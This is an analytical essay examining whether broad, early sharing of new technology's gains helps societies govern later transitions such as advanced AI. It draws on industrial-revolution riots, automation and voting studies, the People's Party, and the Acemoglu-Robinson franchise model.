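# Sharing the gains of new technology early, and whether it helps societies govern later change

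## What the claim says and what its words mean

The early-sharing claim is that broad, early sharing of a new technology's gains makes a society better able to govern later and more disruptive technological change. Its supporters argue that people who receive part of the gain have less cause to fight over the technology. They also argue that, to share the gains, a state has to set up tax offices, registers and appeal courts that it can use again.

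Most of the history behind the claim comes from industrialisation. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, the political scientist Margaret Levi (2019) recounts the harsh conditions workers faced under free markets in the United States and much of Europe from the mid-nineteenth century to the mid-twentieth. Most industrial countries then built a framework of labour rights and benefits that shared the gains from rising productivity more evenly. The framework came late and after much conflict, but it then became one of the reasons people regarded government as rightful.

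Writers on AI have taken up the argument. In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) warn that AI-driven inequality threatens democracy by giving elites more influence and increasing discontent, and they want policy to distribute the gains. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Anton Leicht argues that easing the disruption from human-level AI would protect later decisions about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks.

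### Five premises

The argument has five premises, and a reader may well accept some and doubt others.

1. A new technology whose gains go to a few people brings conflict, and the conflict harms government.
2. Early, broad sharing of the gains reduces that conflict.
3. Sharing also builds the state's power to tax and administer, and strengthens people's belief in its right to govern.
4. What sharing builds lasts into a later and larger transition, and is of use there. (A transition is a period in which a new technology changes how an economy does much of its work and who earns the income from it.)
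5. Advanced AI resembles the earlier technologies closely enough for their history to apply, and leaves enough time for sharing to take effect.

The five premises do not form a single chain, because sharing could help a society later in either of two ways: by reducing the conflict that wears its government down, or by leaving useful institutions behind. Suppose each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. But the route through less conflict needs only the first two premises (0.64), and the route through institutions needs only the third (0.8). The chance that at least one route works is therefore 1 − 0.36 × 0.2, or about 0.93, and multiplying by 0.64 for the last two premises gives 59 per cent. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but both routes depend on those last two premises, that the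 benefits carry over to later change and that AI is like past technologies. If either is false, the argument does not support the conclusion for AI, however well sharing worked in the past.

### What counts as sharing

Distributional policy means any public decision that changes who receives a technology's gains or bears its losses. Suppose a machine takes over half the work in a country's warehouses. The state can pay compensation to the packers who lose their jobs. It can run social insurance, which all workers pay into beforehand and anyone out of work can draw on. It can pay every citizen a dividend from the profits, or take shares in the warehouse firms, which is public ownership. It can let anyone use the machine for free. Or, without transferring any money, it can give the packers bargaining rights so that they can negotiate wages and hours before the machine arrives.

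These forms differ in how well they last. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions, with universal basic capital, under which everyone has a right to a share of the income from capital. A fixed payment shrinks relative to a growing economy, so once average income has doubled, it is worth half as much relative to that income. The payment has to be raised repeatedly to keep up, and the owners whose taxes fund it have reason to lobby against each increase. A share in capital grows with the capital, provided people cannot sell it. This comparison rests on a simple model, since no country has yet made a basic income permanent, but it matters here because the claim is about what remains years later.

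### Early and broad

In one sense, "early" means before people know who will gain most from a technology. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that nobody can be sure who will build the most advanced AI, or where. Extra money means less to the rich than to the poor, so most people should prefer a moderate share for certain to a small chance of a fortune. Suppose one of two people will win 100, each is equally likely to win, and both value money by its square root. Gambling gives each an expected value of ½ × √100, which is 5, while agreeing beforehand to split the prize gives each √50, about 7.1. Once one of them has won, splitting would take the winner from 10 down to about 7.1, so the winner no longer has a selfish reason to agree. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes deals of this kind, which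 are feasible only before AI progress has accelerated enough to reveal the winners.

That explains why people may agree to share more readily at the start. The early-sharing claim also requires time between the sharing and the next transition. Sharing counts as early if it begins while the first technology is still spreading and long enough before the next one for new institutions to settle. Nearly every policy is early relative to some technology. An unemployment scheme introduced two generations after the power loom is too late to help the weavers, but it is early relative to the computer. A fair test therefore requires naming both technologies before looking up the date of the policy.

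Sharing is "broad" if most of the people whom a technology affects can claim a part of the gains, including those who belong to no union or industry strong enough to demand it. A large movement can still be narrow. Levi notes that even in its heyday the American labour movement failed to represent farm, domestic and low-end service workers. How much each person gets is a separate matter. Bostrom and colleagues include the most people, everybody alive when superintelligence arrives, and calculate that a small share of the economy could be enough. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 per cent of it would pay every person $40,000 a year.

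### What governance capacity consists of

Governance capacity is a society's ability to make collective decisions about a problem, carry them out, and win acceptance for them. Its four parts are taxing, administering, settling disputes and being believed.

Tax revenue is a sign of a state's capacity, though an imperfect one. Hanson and Sigman observe in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* that a state which collects taxes must be able to reach its population, keep information on it, employ agents it can trust and enforce compliance. But a country may have low taxes because it wants them low. The United States took significantly more in tax during the two world wars than in peacetime, and Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, reads the peacetime figure as a preference about the size of government.

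Administering means having officials and records good enough to deliver a service or enforce a rule. Courts settle disputes, and so do legislatures, elections and wage negotiations, which give people who lose a decision a way to pursue their complaint other than street protest. State capacity covers only the state's own part in this, which is its power to tax, administer and enforce law. Economists such as Besley and Persson (2009), in *State Capacity, Conflict and Development*, model it as an investment a government makes for the future.

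Legitimacy, the belief among the governed that an authority has a right to their obedience, is harder to build. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, trace it to two sources, a government that people find trustworthy and procedures that they find fair. A government without legitimacy has to spend more on watching and punishing people. Using interviews with 23,151 people in 18 African countries in 2005, Levi and colleagues found considerable evidence that people who judged their government trustworthy and fair were readier to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. The interviewers spoke to each person only once, so part of the link may run the other way, because people who already accept an authority may judge its work kindly.

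Levi's later essay argues that a government may keep its promises and deliver its services and still lack legitimacy, because people also want an acceptable account of why these rulers hold power and why they chose these policies. A state could therefore share the gains of new technology generously without increasing its authority. In *Governing and Organizing for Crisis Management and Civil Protection*, Lægreid and Rykkja (2019) make the related point that a government needs both capacity and legitimacy in an emergency and may well have only one.

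### Three hard cases

Smartphones reached a large part of humanity mainly because prices fell. Under the definitions above that is not distributional policy, since no public decision determined who should gain, and a price war among phone makers does not help a state learn to collect taxes or keep registers. It is also unclear how much of the gains was shared, because phone owners got the use of the technology but none of the profits. Growiec and colleagues cite a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for the ownership of public stock in the United States, where 0 means that everyone owns the same amount and 1 means that one person owns everything. If cheap phones did reduce disputes over digital technology, that would count against the need for policy, because the market would have reduced them without it.

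A single emergency cheque to every household is a broad distributional policy, and possibly an early one. It may reduce conflict for a while, but it creates no entitlement, meaning a benefit that people can claim by law and that is hard to withdraw. It could still add to the state's administrative capacity, which Hanson and Sigman define to include data collection and record keeping. This happens if the state has to compile a register of residents to send the cheque, because it keeps the register afterwards, but not if it uses an old tax list.

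A pension for one well-organised group, such as railway workers, is lasting, backed by law and in need of administration, so it could build a capable pension office. But it doesn't share gains broadly, and it may even reduce the state's legitimacy. Levi and colleagues expect disobedience to rise when governments apply laws unevenly or target certain groups, though most of their examples concern unfair burdens, and extending the point to unfair benefits is an inference. Such a pension becomes broad sharing when the state opens it to everyone else. If that takes fifty years, broad sharing starts fifty years later than the founding date suggests.

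### Three other arguments for sharing

Many people favour sharing because they think it is just. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still bear some of the risk from superintelligence. They argue that fairness entitles her to some of the benefit. This argument would hold even if sharing did nothing to help societies govern, and they treat it separately from their wish for political systems that maintain order and adapt to change. Fairness and stability can also conflict. Buying off the group most likely to riot, for example, might steady a government but be unfair.

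Growth can occur without sharing. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI raises total output but lowers the wages of the workers it can replace in absolute terms, and their losses can exceed the gains from growth. The early-sharing claim also doesn't require sharing to raise growth. A policy that slightly reduced output but left behind a better tax office would still fit the claim.

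Sharing may also win votes, but approval of the people in office is different from belief that the office has a right to govern. A party can win an election by sending voters money without making the state more capable. Conversely, a tax reform might lose a government the next election but serve its successors for decades.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for the premise that narrow gains bring harmful conflict would be a comparison of similar places where the same technology enriched few people in one and many in the other. It would support the premise if the first place had more unrest or more political capture by the rich, and worse government afterwards. Looser parallels are weaker evidence. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* reports that trust in political institutions fell in Portugal, Greece and Spain as unemployment rose in the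 early 2010s, but the cause was the eurozone crisis, so the episode links lost jobs to lost trust without showing any effect of technology. Evidence that conflict forced governments to create labour rights and benefits would count against the premise, because it would mean that some conflict improves government.

Whether sharing reduces conflict is difficult to test because governments tend to give relief where they fear unrest most. A simple comparison would find the most relief in the most restless places, making relief look useless or harmful. A good study would look at places that got relief for reasons unrelated to unrest. The premise would be weaker if unrest fell just as fast without relief, or if relief raised hopes that the state then disappointed.

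It is hard to show that sharing builds the state, because a state that can already tax and keep records finds it easier to share. Besley and Persson show that countries which collect more tax also protect property better and are richer, but they warn against treating this correlation as causal. Stronger evidence would be an office, a register or a rise in tax compliance that resulted from a sharing scheme.

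A historian can test for carry-over by checking whether officials in the later transition used the earlier law, fund or register. Institutions can weaken in the meantime, as American unions did. Their membership fell from over 35 per cent of private-sector workers in 1954 to 6.4 per cent by 2016, and Levi adds that young workers had stopped crediting them with the rise in living standards. Supporters of early sharing also have to show that it works better than a more direct method. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes starting early on designing institutions for new areas of governance, such as the rights of digital beings, and a society might do better to build those than to hope that a pension office will adapt.

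The evidence can only address how closely AI resembles earlier technologies and how quickly AI will develop. Earlier machines left most people with work that they could refuse to do. In a model by Growiec and colleagues, AI can do every essential task without people, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. If that happens, the history of strikes and wage bargains will be a poor guide to what follows. Leicht assumes that years will separate human-level AI from superintelligence. If the gap is only a few months, a new insurance scheme will barely have begun to pay out by the time superintelligence arrives.

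## Whether new technology brings conflict when its gains go to a few

Historians and economists have found a good deal of evidence for the first premise's claim that gains that go to a few bring conflict, but much less for its claim that the conflict harms government. Most of their studies compare places that got more of the machines with places that got fewer, so they measure the effects of losing work to machines, which is only part of the question.

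Conflict could harm government in three ways, any of which can happen without the others. People may riot, and restoring order then takes public money and lives. They may vote for parties that promise to dismantle existing institutions. Or their resistance, or a ruler's fear of it, may stop a useful technology from spreading.

### Engels' pause

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent, while the average real wage (what a wage can buy) rose by only 12 per cent. Profits grew from about 20 per cent of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth, and labour's share fell from about 60 per cent to around half. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) names this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose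 by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

Allen uses one model to explain why wages first lagged and later recovered. The new machinery raised the demand for capital, so the return on capital rose from about 10 per cent a year to more than 20. Owners saved and invested part of their profits, and wages began to keep pace once the stock of capital had caught up with what the new techniques required. On this account, wages recovered without any policy of sharing the gains, and a heavy tax on profits in 1820, paid out to workers, might have delayed the recovery by cutting investment. That inference depends on the model's assumption that all saving comes from property income, and it would fail if the state had invested the tax revenue itself.

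The economist Gregory Clark disputes the figures. He estimates that wages grew faster and output more slowly, which would make workers the winners of the industrial revolution. Allen finds neither series convincing, and Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, add that working hours rose by about 20 per cent, so hourly pay may have fallen. Whoever is right about average pay, some groups did very badly. The spread of the power loom, for example, reduced hand-loom weavers' earnings to bare subsistence.

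### Machine breaking

Workers resisted the machines from time to time throughout the pause. The best known are the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery between 1811 and 1813. Frey and colleagues report that the government sent 12,000 troops against them, more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula to fight Napoleon in 1808, and that the rioters won nothing.

The best evidence that machines caused unrest comes from the Captain Swing riots. They began in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine breaking. The rioters were farm labourers and village craftsmen. Threshing, or beating the grain out of the husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven threshing machine let one worker do the work of five.

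In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) located the machines using newspaper advertisements and agricultural surveys from before the riots, and matched them with riots across 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with one. After allowing for population density, the share of farm workers, region and distance from the first riot, they found that each extra machine was associated with 0.35 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

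Farmers may have bought fewer machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the machines' effect on riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type, which does not depend on farmers' expectations. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and the share of heavy clay soil in a parish helps predict how much wheat its farmers grew. Other things equal, a parish entirely on heavy clay had 0.033 fewer machines and 0.214 fewer riots than a parish with none. If soil affected riots only through the machines, these figures imply about 6.5 riots per machine (0.214 ÷ 0.033).

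That is about eighteen times the simpler estimate, and it is hard to take literally. The search found only about 600 machines in all of England and Wales, yet rioters attacked 514 in the second half of 1830 alone, so there were probably several unrecorded machines for each recorded one. Soil may also have affected unrest in other ways, such as through the amount of farm work available. There is good evidence that machines led to riots, but the evidence on how many they caused is poor. Machines were also far from the only cause. The figures imply that about nine in ten of the parishes that rioted had no machine on record. The thin record explains some of that, but 1830 also brought a bad harvest, news of revolution in France and Belgium, and strain on parish poor relief.

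Two local conditions changed the effect of machines on rioting. Parishes near manufacturing towns had fewer riots, probably because people there could leave for other work. Machines led to more riots where landowners had earlier enclosed the common land, so that villagers could no longer use it. Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?*, calls violent resistance to enclosure in the eighteenth century minimal. Losing the common land therefore seems to have made villagers readier to revolt when machines arrived, even though few had revolted over the enclosures themselves. This is the closest the British evidence comes to the early-sharing claim, since it links how one economic change was handled to how people received another.

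The state deployed the army against the riots and courts passed 252 death sentences, but the riots did not bring the government down. Caprettini and Voth note that they led to a period of institutional reform. If so, some of the conflict improved government, which counts against the second half of the premise.

### Votes

In a democracy, people who lose work to machines can respond by voting. Since the 1970s, the main losers from computers have been routine workers, such as clerks and assembly workers, whose tasks follow rules that a programmer can write down. Gallego and Kurer (2022) review the research on how these workers vote in *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*. The most consistent finding is that they turn against the political establishment, particularly by supporting the populist radical right.

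Anelli, Colantone and Stanig studied the political effects of automation in 13 Western European countries. A person's current job is a poor guide to how much automation has harmed them, because someone who would once have worked in a factory may now have a shop job that looks safe from robots. The researchers therefore estimated which occupations each person would probably have held before automation, scored those occupations for their risk of automation, and combined the result with how fast robots spread in the person's region. They found that greater vulnerability to robots increased support for the radical right.

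Frey and colleagues studied the 2016 American presidential election by comparing local exposure to robots with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties. They measured exposure in 722 commuting zones, the areas within which people travel to work. For each zone, they multiplied the share of workers in each industry in 2011 by the national rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry from 2011 to 2015, then added up the results.

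In the simplest comparison, each extra point of robot exposure was associated with a rise of 2.0 percentage points in the Republican vote share. Allowing for demography, industry, Chinese imports and differences between states reduced the figure to 0.5. A local slump shortly before the election could still have distorted that estimate. Recalculating exposure from each area's mix of industries in 1980, to address this problem, gave 1.3 points. A further check, based on robot adoption in ten European countries, was too imprecise in its fullest version to be conclusive.

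Frey and colleagues use the 1.3 estimate to calculate that if robot exposure had risen by 95 per cent less, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and the election by 278 electoral votes to 260. This result is fragile, because Pennsylvania flips by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and with the 0.5 estimate only Michigan flips and Donald Trump still wins. Gallego and Kurer also point out that car makers use more than 70 per cent of the robots in the standard international data, so we may learn more from such studies about car-making regions than about automation in general.

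### Staying at home

Hardship does not always produce protest. *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2023) used a similar exposure score to study voting between 2000 and 2016. To isolate the effect of technology from local conditions, it predicted American robot use from robot adoption in five European countries that were ahead of the United States. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation (the typical spread between areas, here about half a robot per thousand workers) cut eight-year growth in presidential votes by 1 percentage point, compared with average growth of 7.9 per cent. Turnout fell by about half a percentage point. Nationally, this amounts to roughly a million fewer voters in each eight-year period.

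Chinese imports had no such effect on turnout in presidential elections, although they did similar damage to incomes. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure lowered the change in yearly household income per adult by $571 for robots and $762 for imports. Respondents in an online experiment thought layoffs from automation were more inevitable than layoffs from trade, and that the federal government was less able to do anything about them. This may explain the difference in turnout, because people have less reason to vote if they don't think politics can help.

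This finding complicates the 2016 result. Frey and colleagues measured the Republican share of the two-party vote, which would also rise if some Democratic voters stayed home and nobody switched parties. They could not tell from county totals which had happened. Panel surveys in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, which follow the same people over time, suggest that people respond both by switching parties and by abstaining. Kurer found that routine workers who still held a threatened job were especially likely to vote for right-wing populists, while those who had become unemployed tended to abstain.

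Abstention harms government less visibly than rioting does. Chugunova and colleagues warn that politicians may neglect people who stop voting, so that policy keeps ignoring their losses and makes them worse. They also found that parties buy fewer and cheaper campaign advertisements in the regions with the most robots. Such a government may look stable while knowing less and less about part of its population.

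A vote for a challenger is an ordinary part of democracy. It harms government only if the winners go on to weaken institutions the society needs, and election results alone cannot show whether they did.

### The People's Party

The clearest case of a revolt that government absorbed comes from the United States in the 1890s. The People's Party, or Populists, campaigned for free silver, the unlimited coining of silver money, which would have raised prices and lightened farmers' debts. In *Railroads and the Silver Shoes of Populism*, Anelli, Morelli and Pappalettera (2026) trace the party's rise to the railroads. Cheaper transport made farmers compete with distant counties as well as neighbouring ones. Anelli and colleagues calculated how much this competition grew in each county between 1870 and 1890. A rise of one standard deviation added nearly 3 percentage points to the party's vote in the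 1894 congressional elections. The effect was concentrated in counties that depended on a few crops, where losing a market hit many farmers at once.

Anelli and colleagues argue that such voters turned away from politicians who asked for discretion and towards those who committed to specific policies. The main parties then adopted the Populists' demands, voters believed them, and the movement dissolved. They think this worked because the government had the money and the institutional room to rebuild trust, and that today's populism lasts longer because those conditions no longer hold. But the concessions came after the revolt, so the episode is better evidence for late sharing than for early sharing.

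Other studies explain the same votes differently. *Populists at the Polls* (2019) finds that in the presidential election of 1896, William Jennings Bryan, the free-silver candidate, did well where railroads were sparse, interest rates high and crop prices falling. The two results may be compatible, since a county with little track of its own can still lose customers to counties with plenty. *The First Wave of Globalization and the Electoral Populism* (2026) finds that counties with better connections to the major ports gave populists more votes, which suggests that trade was the cause. Railroads made much of that trade possible, so it may be a mistake to look for an effect of technology alone.

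The Populists are also a poor example of harm to government. University College Dublin's *Should history change the way we think about populism?* points out that they wanted to broaden political participation, whereas populists are usually criticized for narrowing the idea of who counts as the people.

### Blocked technology

Frey and colleagues write that rulers before the industrial revolution often banned labour-saving devices because they feared unrest, which may be one reason economies grew so little for so long. The British government was the first to act consistently against people who tried to stop the machines. Mokyr describes Parliament as friendly to innovation and willing to back industrialists with force, while workers and vested interests almost everywhere in Europe were resisting new methods.

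Discontent over a new technology can therefore lead governments to block it, instead of leading to violence. A government that gives in to machine breakers keeps the peace but loses the technology, whereas Britain kept its machines and had to pay for troops. Counting only riots would underestimate the effects of discontent, because a ruler who bans a machine in advance has no riots to record.

Force may not have fully protected the technology. The working-paper abstract of *Rage Against the Machines* reports that the adoption of new technology and the rate of patenting slowed for decades in areas that had seen Swing riots. The published article's abstract omits this claim, so the claim deserves less weight than the finding that machines led to riots. The wish to restrain machines has lasted. In a 2017 survey that Frey and colleagues cite, 58 per cent of Americans wanted limits on how many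 jobs businesses could replace with machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper than people. But answering a survey takes little effort, so this is weak evidence that a ban would follow.

### Quiet transitions and misplaced blame

Many occupations have disappeared without a revolt. Railroad telegraphers, telephone operators and dockers lost work to automation in twentieth-century America, but most workers could move to better-paid jobs because manufacturing was growing and people were staying longer at school. Frey and colleagues take this as evidence that resistance depends on who benefits. The example does support that view, but the labour market spread the gains in this case, so it does not show whether public policy could do the same when new jobs do not appear.

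Gallego and Kurer stress that digital technology has created more winners than losers. In British data, workers in industries that invested in computing received gradual wage rises and became more likely to vote for the party in power. In Germany, regions with more robots lost factory jobs but gained a larger number of jobs in services and other non-routine work. These winners attract less attention than angry voters, but they may do much to keep politics stable.

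The evidence as a whole suggests that conflict is triggered by large losses concentrated in one place or trade, rather than by gains going to a few. In the cases with the firmest evidence, the people who reacted had suffered a loss of this kind, such as the loss of winter threshing, a single crop or a car plant. In Britain, wages lagged behind output for sixty years, but large-scale violence broke out only now and then. Digital technology has benefited a great many people and still provoked a backlash.

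Sharing the gains broadly could leave the people most likely to revolt almost as badly off as they would be without it. Suppose a machine adds £1 billion a year to national income and costs 10,000 workers their wages of £25,000 each. If the state shares the whole billion equally among 50 million people, everyone gets £20, including the workers who lost £25,000. A quarter of the money would have replaced their wages in full.

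Even a well-targeted payment may not address voters' grievances, because they often blame something other than technology. Gallego and Kurer say this is because technological change is hard to see, people are quick to blame outsiders, and politicians gain more from talking about trade or immigration. Trump barely mentioned technology in 2016, and Chugunova and colleagues found that campaign advertisements in regions with many robots were more likely to discuss jobs lost to trade. Some people do blame technology, though. In a 2014 survey of out-of-work Americans aged 25 to 54, 35 per cent said being replaced by technology was one reason they had no job, slightly more than cited jobs going overseas.

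People who blame the wrong cause for their trouble are likely to support policies that leave the real cause untouched, such as tariffs on a factory's foreign rivals when robots replaced its workers. Misplaced blame might also help explain why, as *What is Work For?* (2026) notes, generous welfare did not appear to soften earlier backlashes. Someone who blames immigration for a lost job may not see a share of the profits from robots as a solution.

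## Why a promise to share is believed or not

People offered a share of a technology's gains have to believe that the sharing will continue. The gains build up over decades, but the unrest that frightens a government into sharing them may last only a few months. Everybody can foresee that once calm returns, the people in power can stop paying. This inability of rulers to bind themselves to a promise after the pressure that produced it has passed is called the commitment problem. An offer that nobody believes will not reduce conflict, and if the sharing stops, it leaves nothing to build on in a later transition.

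The standard account is a model in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, which tries to explain why the rich men who ruled nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer people, who would use it to tax them.

### How the model works

The model has a poor majority and a rich elite, who at first hold all the power. Everyone owns some capital. The government can tax everyone at one rate and hand out the revenue in equal amounts, so any tax moves money from rich to poor. People can also use their capital at home, where the government cannot tax it, and this limits the tax rate. A unit of capital earns A in the market and a smaller amount, B, at home. If the tax rate goes above (A − B)/A, everyone produces at home and the government collects nothing.

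In a simple model, the poor can revolt. A revolt always succeeds and the rich lose everything, but the fighting destroys some or all of the capital that the poor would take over. In quiet periods it would destroy all the capital, so nobody revolts. In any period there is a probability q that conditions change, perhaps because of a war or a slump, so that a useful part of the capital would survive a revolt. The threat lasts for that period only, and the chance of another in the next period is again q.

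When the poor pose a threat, the elite can prevent a revolt in two ways. They can keep power and pay transfers, up to the tax ceiling, or they can give everyone the vote, after which the poor majority permanently sets the tax at the ceiling. The elite prefer transfers because they have to pay them only while a threat lasts.

The poor will accept transfers only if they expect enough of them. If threats are rare, payments will stop when the current threat passes and may not resume for many years. If threats are frequent, the elite will soon have to pay again, so the poor can count on future payments without trusting a promise. Acemoglu and Robinson show that the elite can keep the peace with transfers and stay in power when the frequency of threats is above a cut-off, q*. Below it, the transfers the poor can expect are too small, and the elite extend the vote. This is surprising, since one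 might expect the best-organised poor to win the vote first.

### A worked example

Let A be 1 and B be 0.7, which makes the tax ceiling 30 per cent. Average capital is 1 per person. The poor are 80 per cent of the population and own 0.4 each, which leaves 3.4 for each member of the elite. Everyone values income next year at 0.9 of the same income this year, and 40 per cent of the capital survives a revolt. A poor person's yearly income then depends on what happens:

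| Outcome | Calculation | Yearly income |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 1 × 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Revolt | 0.4 × 1 ÷ 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Democracy | 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 | 0.58 |

A revolt would raise a poor person's yearly income from 0.40 to 0.50 for ever, a gain worth 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 1.00, today. In a year when revolt threatens, the elite can pay at most 0.18, which raises the poor person's income from 0.40 to 0.58 that year. The rest has to come from payments in later years. If each later year brings a threat, and so a payment, with probability q, those payments are together worth 1.62q today. The poor accept if 0.18 + 1.62q is at least 1.00, so the elite can pay and keep power if threats come in about 51% of years or more.

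If only 30 per cent of the capital survives, a revolt would give the poor 0.375, less than the 0.40 they already have. Revolt is then no threat, and the elite need not share anything, however often conditions change. The same is true whenever less than 32 per cent survives. If more than about 46 per cent survived, a revolt would give the poor more than the 0.58 they get from democracy, and even the vote would not prevent it. The elite share in this model only because the poor could gain by force, so it matters whether AI will remove people's leverage.

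Inequality makes a promise of transfers less credible. If the poor own 0.3 each instead of 0.4, q*, the frequency of threats needed to make the promise credible, rises from 0.51 to about 0.95. The elite could then avoid giving the vote only if threats were almost constant. If the poor own more than 0.5 each, revolt is no longer worthwhile for them, so the threat disappears.

### A correction

*Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) revised the proposition that states the cut-off, q*, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that revision. The half of the proposition about frequent threats still holds when reworked. The problem is below q*, where threats are rarer. There the original proof assumes that the poor will revolt if the elite refuse them the vote, however much the elite pay them.

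But if the poor expect to get the vote at the next threat, they may do better to take the money now and wait. In the example, with a threat in one year out of five, this is worth about 0.53 a year to them, compared with 0.50 for revolt. The elite would then pay now and keep power a little longer, so the prediction that they always extend the vote at the first threat fails. In the example, that prediction is sure to hold only if q, the chance of a threat in any year, is below about 0.09.

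The prediction about who gets the vote, and when, is therefore less certain than it looked in 2000. But people can still believe in a promised payment if they will soon be able to force another one, and this point matters more for sharing.

### Frequent threats in Germany and Russia

Acemoglu and Robinson use the cut-off to explain why Britain and France extended the vote while Germany built an early welfare state, including Bismarck's social insurance, and became a full democracy only in 1919. This is puzzling because at the end of the nineteenth century Germany had the largest left-wing party in Europe and a strong labour movement, while unions mattered little in Britain and France. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that German workers were such a constant threat that they could rely on benefits without holding power. This is only one case, and the comparison depends on what counts as democracy.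 German men over 25 could vote in national elections from the 1870s, but the parliament they elected could not appoint ministers.

A larger test comes from Russia. In 1864, three years after freeing the serfs, the tsar's government set up district assemblies that could levy taxes and pay for schools and health care. It set the peasants' share of the seats separately for each district. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) compares these shares across 365 districts with the number of years between 1851 and 1863 in which each district had peasant unrest. If the model is right, peasants in the most restless districts should have received a smaller share of the seats.

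Peasants had a smaller share in more restless districts, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the simplest comparison, going from a fairly quiet district to a fairly restless one (from the 25th to the 75th percentile of unrest) lowered their share by only about one percentage point. Because records of unrest are patchy, Dower and colleagues also predicted unrest from how common serfdom had been in each district. With that method, the share fell from 48.3 per cent to 38.5 per cent, a drop about ten times as large.

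The government may simply have been afraid to give seats to peasants who might use them. In Solikamsk, a district with a history of large peasant protests, the authorities gave the few landowning nobles more seats than there were nobles eligible to fill them. The model also requires that restless peasants without seats received money or services instead. Dower and colleagues checked this by counting new rural schools. Under the model, unrest should have increased school-building more in districts that had no assembly, but the link between unrest and new schools was more negative there. The pattern of seats fits the model, but the evidence on schools counts against the model's explanation of that pattern.

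### The Reform Act of 1832

Britain's Reform Act of 1832 can be used to test the idea that people with power give some of it up because they fear revolt. The Act moved parliamentary seats from nearly empty boroughs to the counties and growing industrial cities, and gave the vote to town householders with property worth at least £10 a year. In March 1831 the bill passed its first important vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, then asked the king for a new election, which was in effect a referendum on reform. The Whigs and a handful of Radicals supported the bill, and nearly all the Tories opposed it.

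Most of the Swing riots happened between the elections of 1830 and 1831. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, used this timing to test whether voters near the riots swung towards reform. For each of the 244 English constituencies, they counted how many of 2,818 recorded riots happened within 10 kilometres. The reformers' average share of a constituency's seats rose from 43 to 57 per cent between the two elections. After controlling for earlier voting, patronage, jobs and other local conditions, they found that the riots explained about half of this rise.

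Labourers might have rioted more, or less, in places that already leaned towards reform. To allow for this, Aidt and Franck used the fact that the riots began in the village of Sevenoaks in Kent and spread along the roads. They predicted the number of riots near each constituency from its travel time on foot from Sevenoaks. This estimate, and another that compared similar constituencies with and without riots, were two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole rise. Distance from Kent could have affected politics in other ways, though they accounted for each constituency's links with London. They also found that the riots did not predict the 1830 result, as expected if the riots themselves changed people's minds.

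This is strong evidence that fear moved voters, but it fits the rest of the model badly. The farm labourers who rioted did not get the vote. The Act enlarged the electorate from 2 or 3 per cent of the English population to 4 to 6 per cent. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that a partial extension of the vote has no value as a promise unless it gives the poor a majority. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters hoped to separate radical leaders from the rural and urban poor. That would appease potential organisers of a revolt without committing anyone to share with the rioters.

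Members of Parliament seem to have responded to other pressures. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important part in the vote of March 1831. Members whose counties would gain seats had a further reason to vote for the bill. Violence in towns had some influence, but violence in the countryside had none. Scholars also dispute what the government intended. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey as saying he wanted reform to prevent revolution, but Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misread him.

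The Reform Act of 1867 is closer to the model. It followed a sharp slump and riots in Hyde Park, and it gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency. Redistribution followed. The share of ten-year-olds enrolled in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900, and taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to about 19 per cent by 1927. But workers who took the vote as a promise of state pensions and health and unemployment insurance had to wait some forty years, because Britain introduced these only between 1906 and 1914.

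### Other explanations

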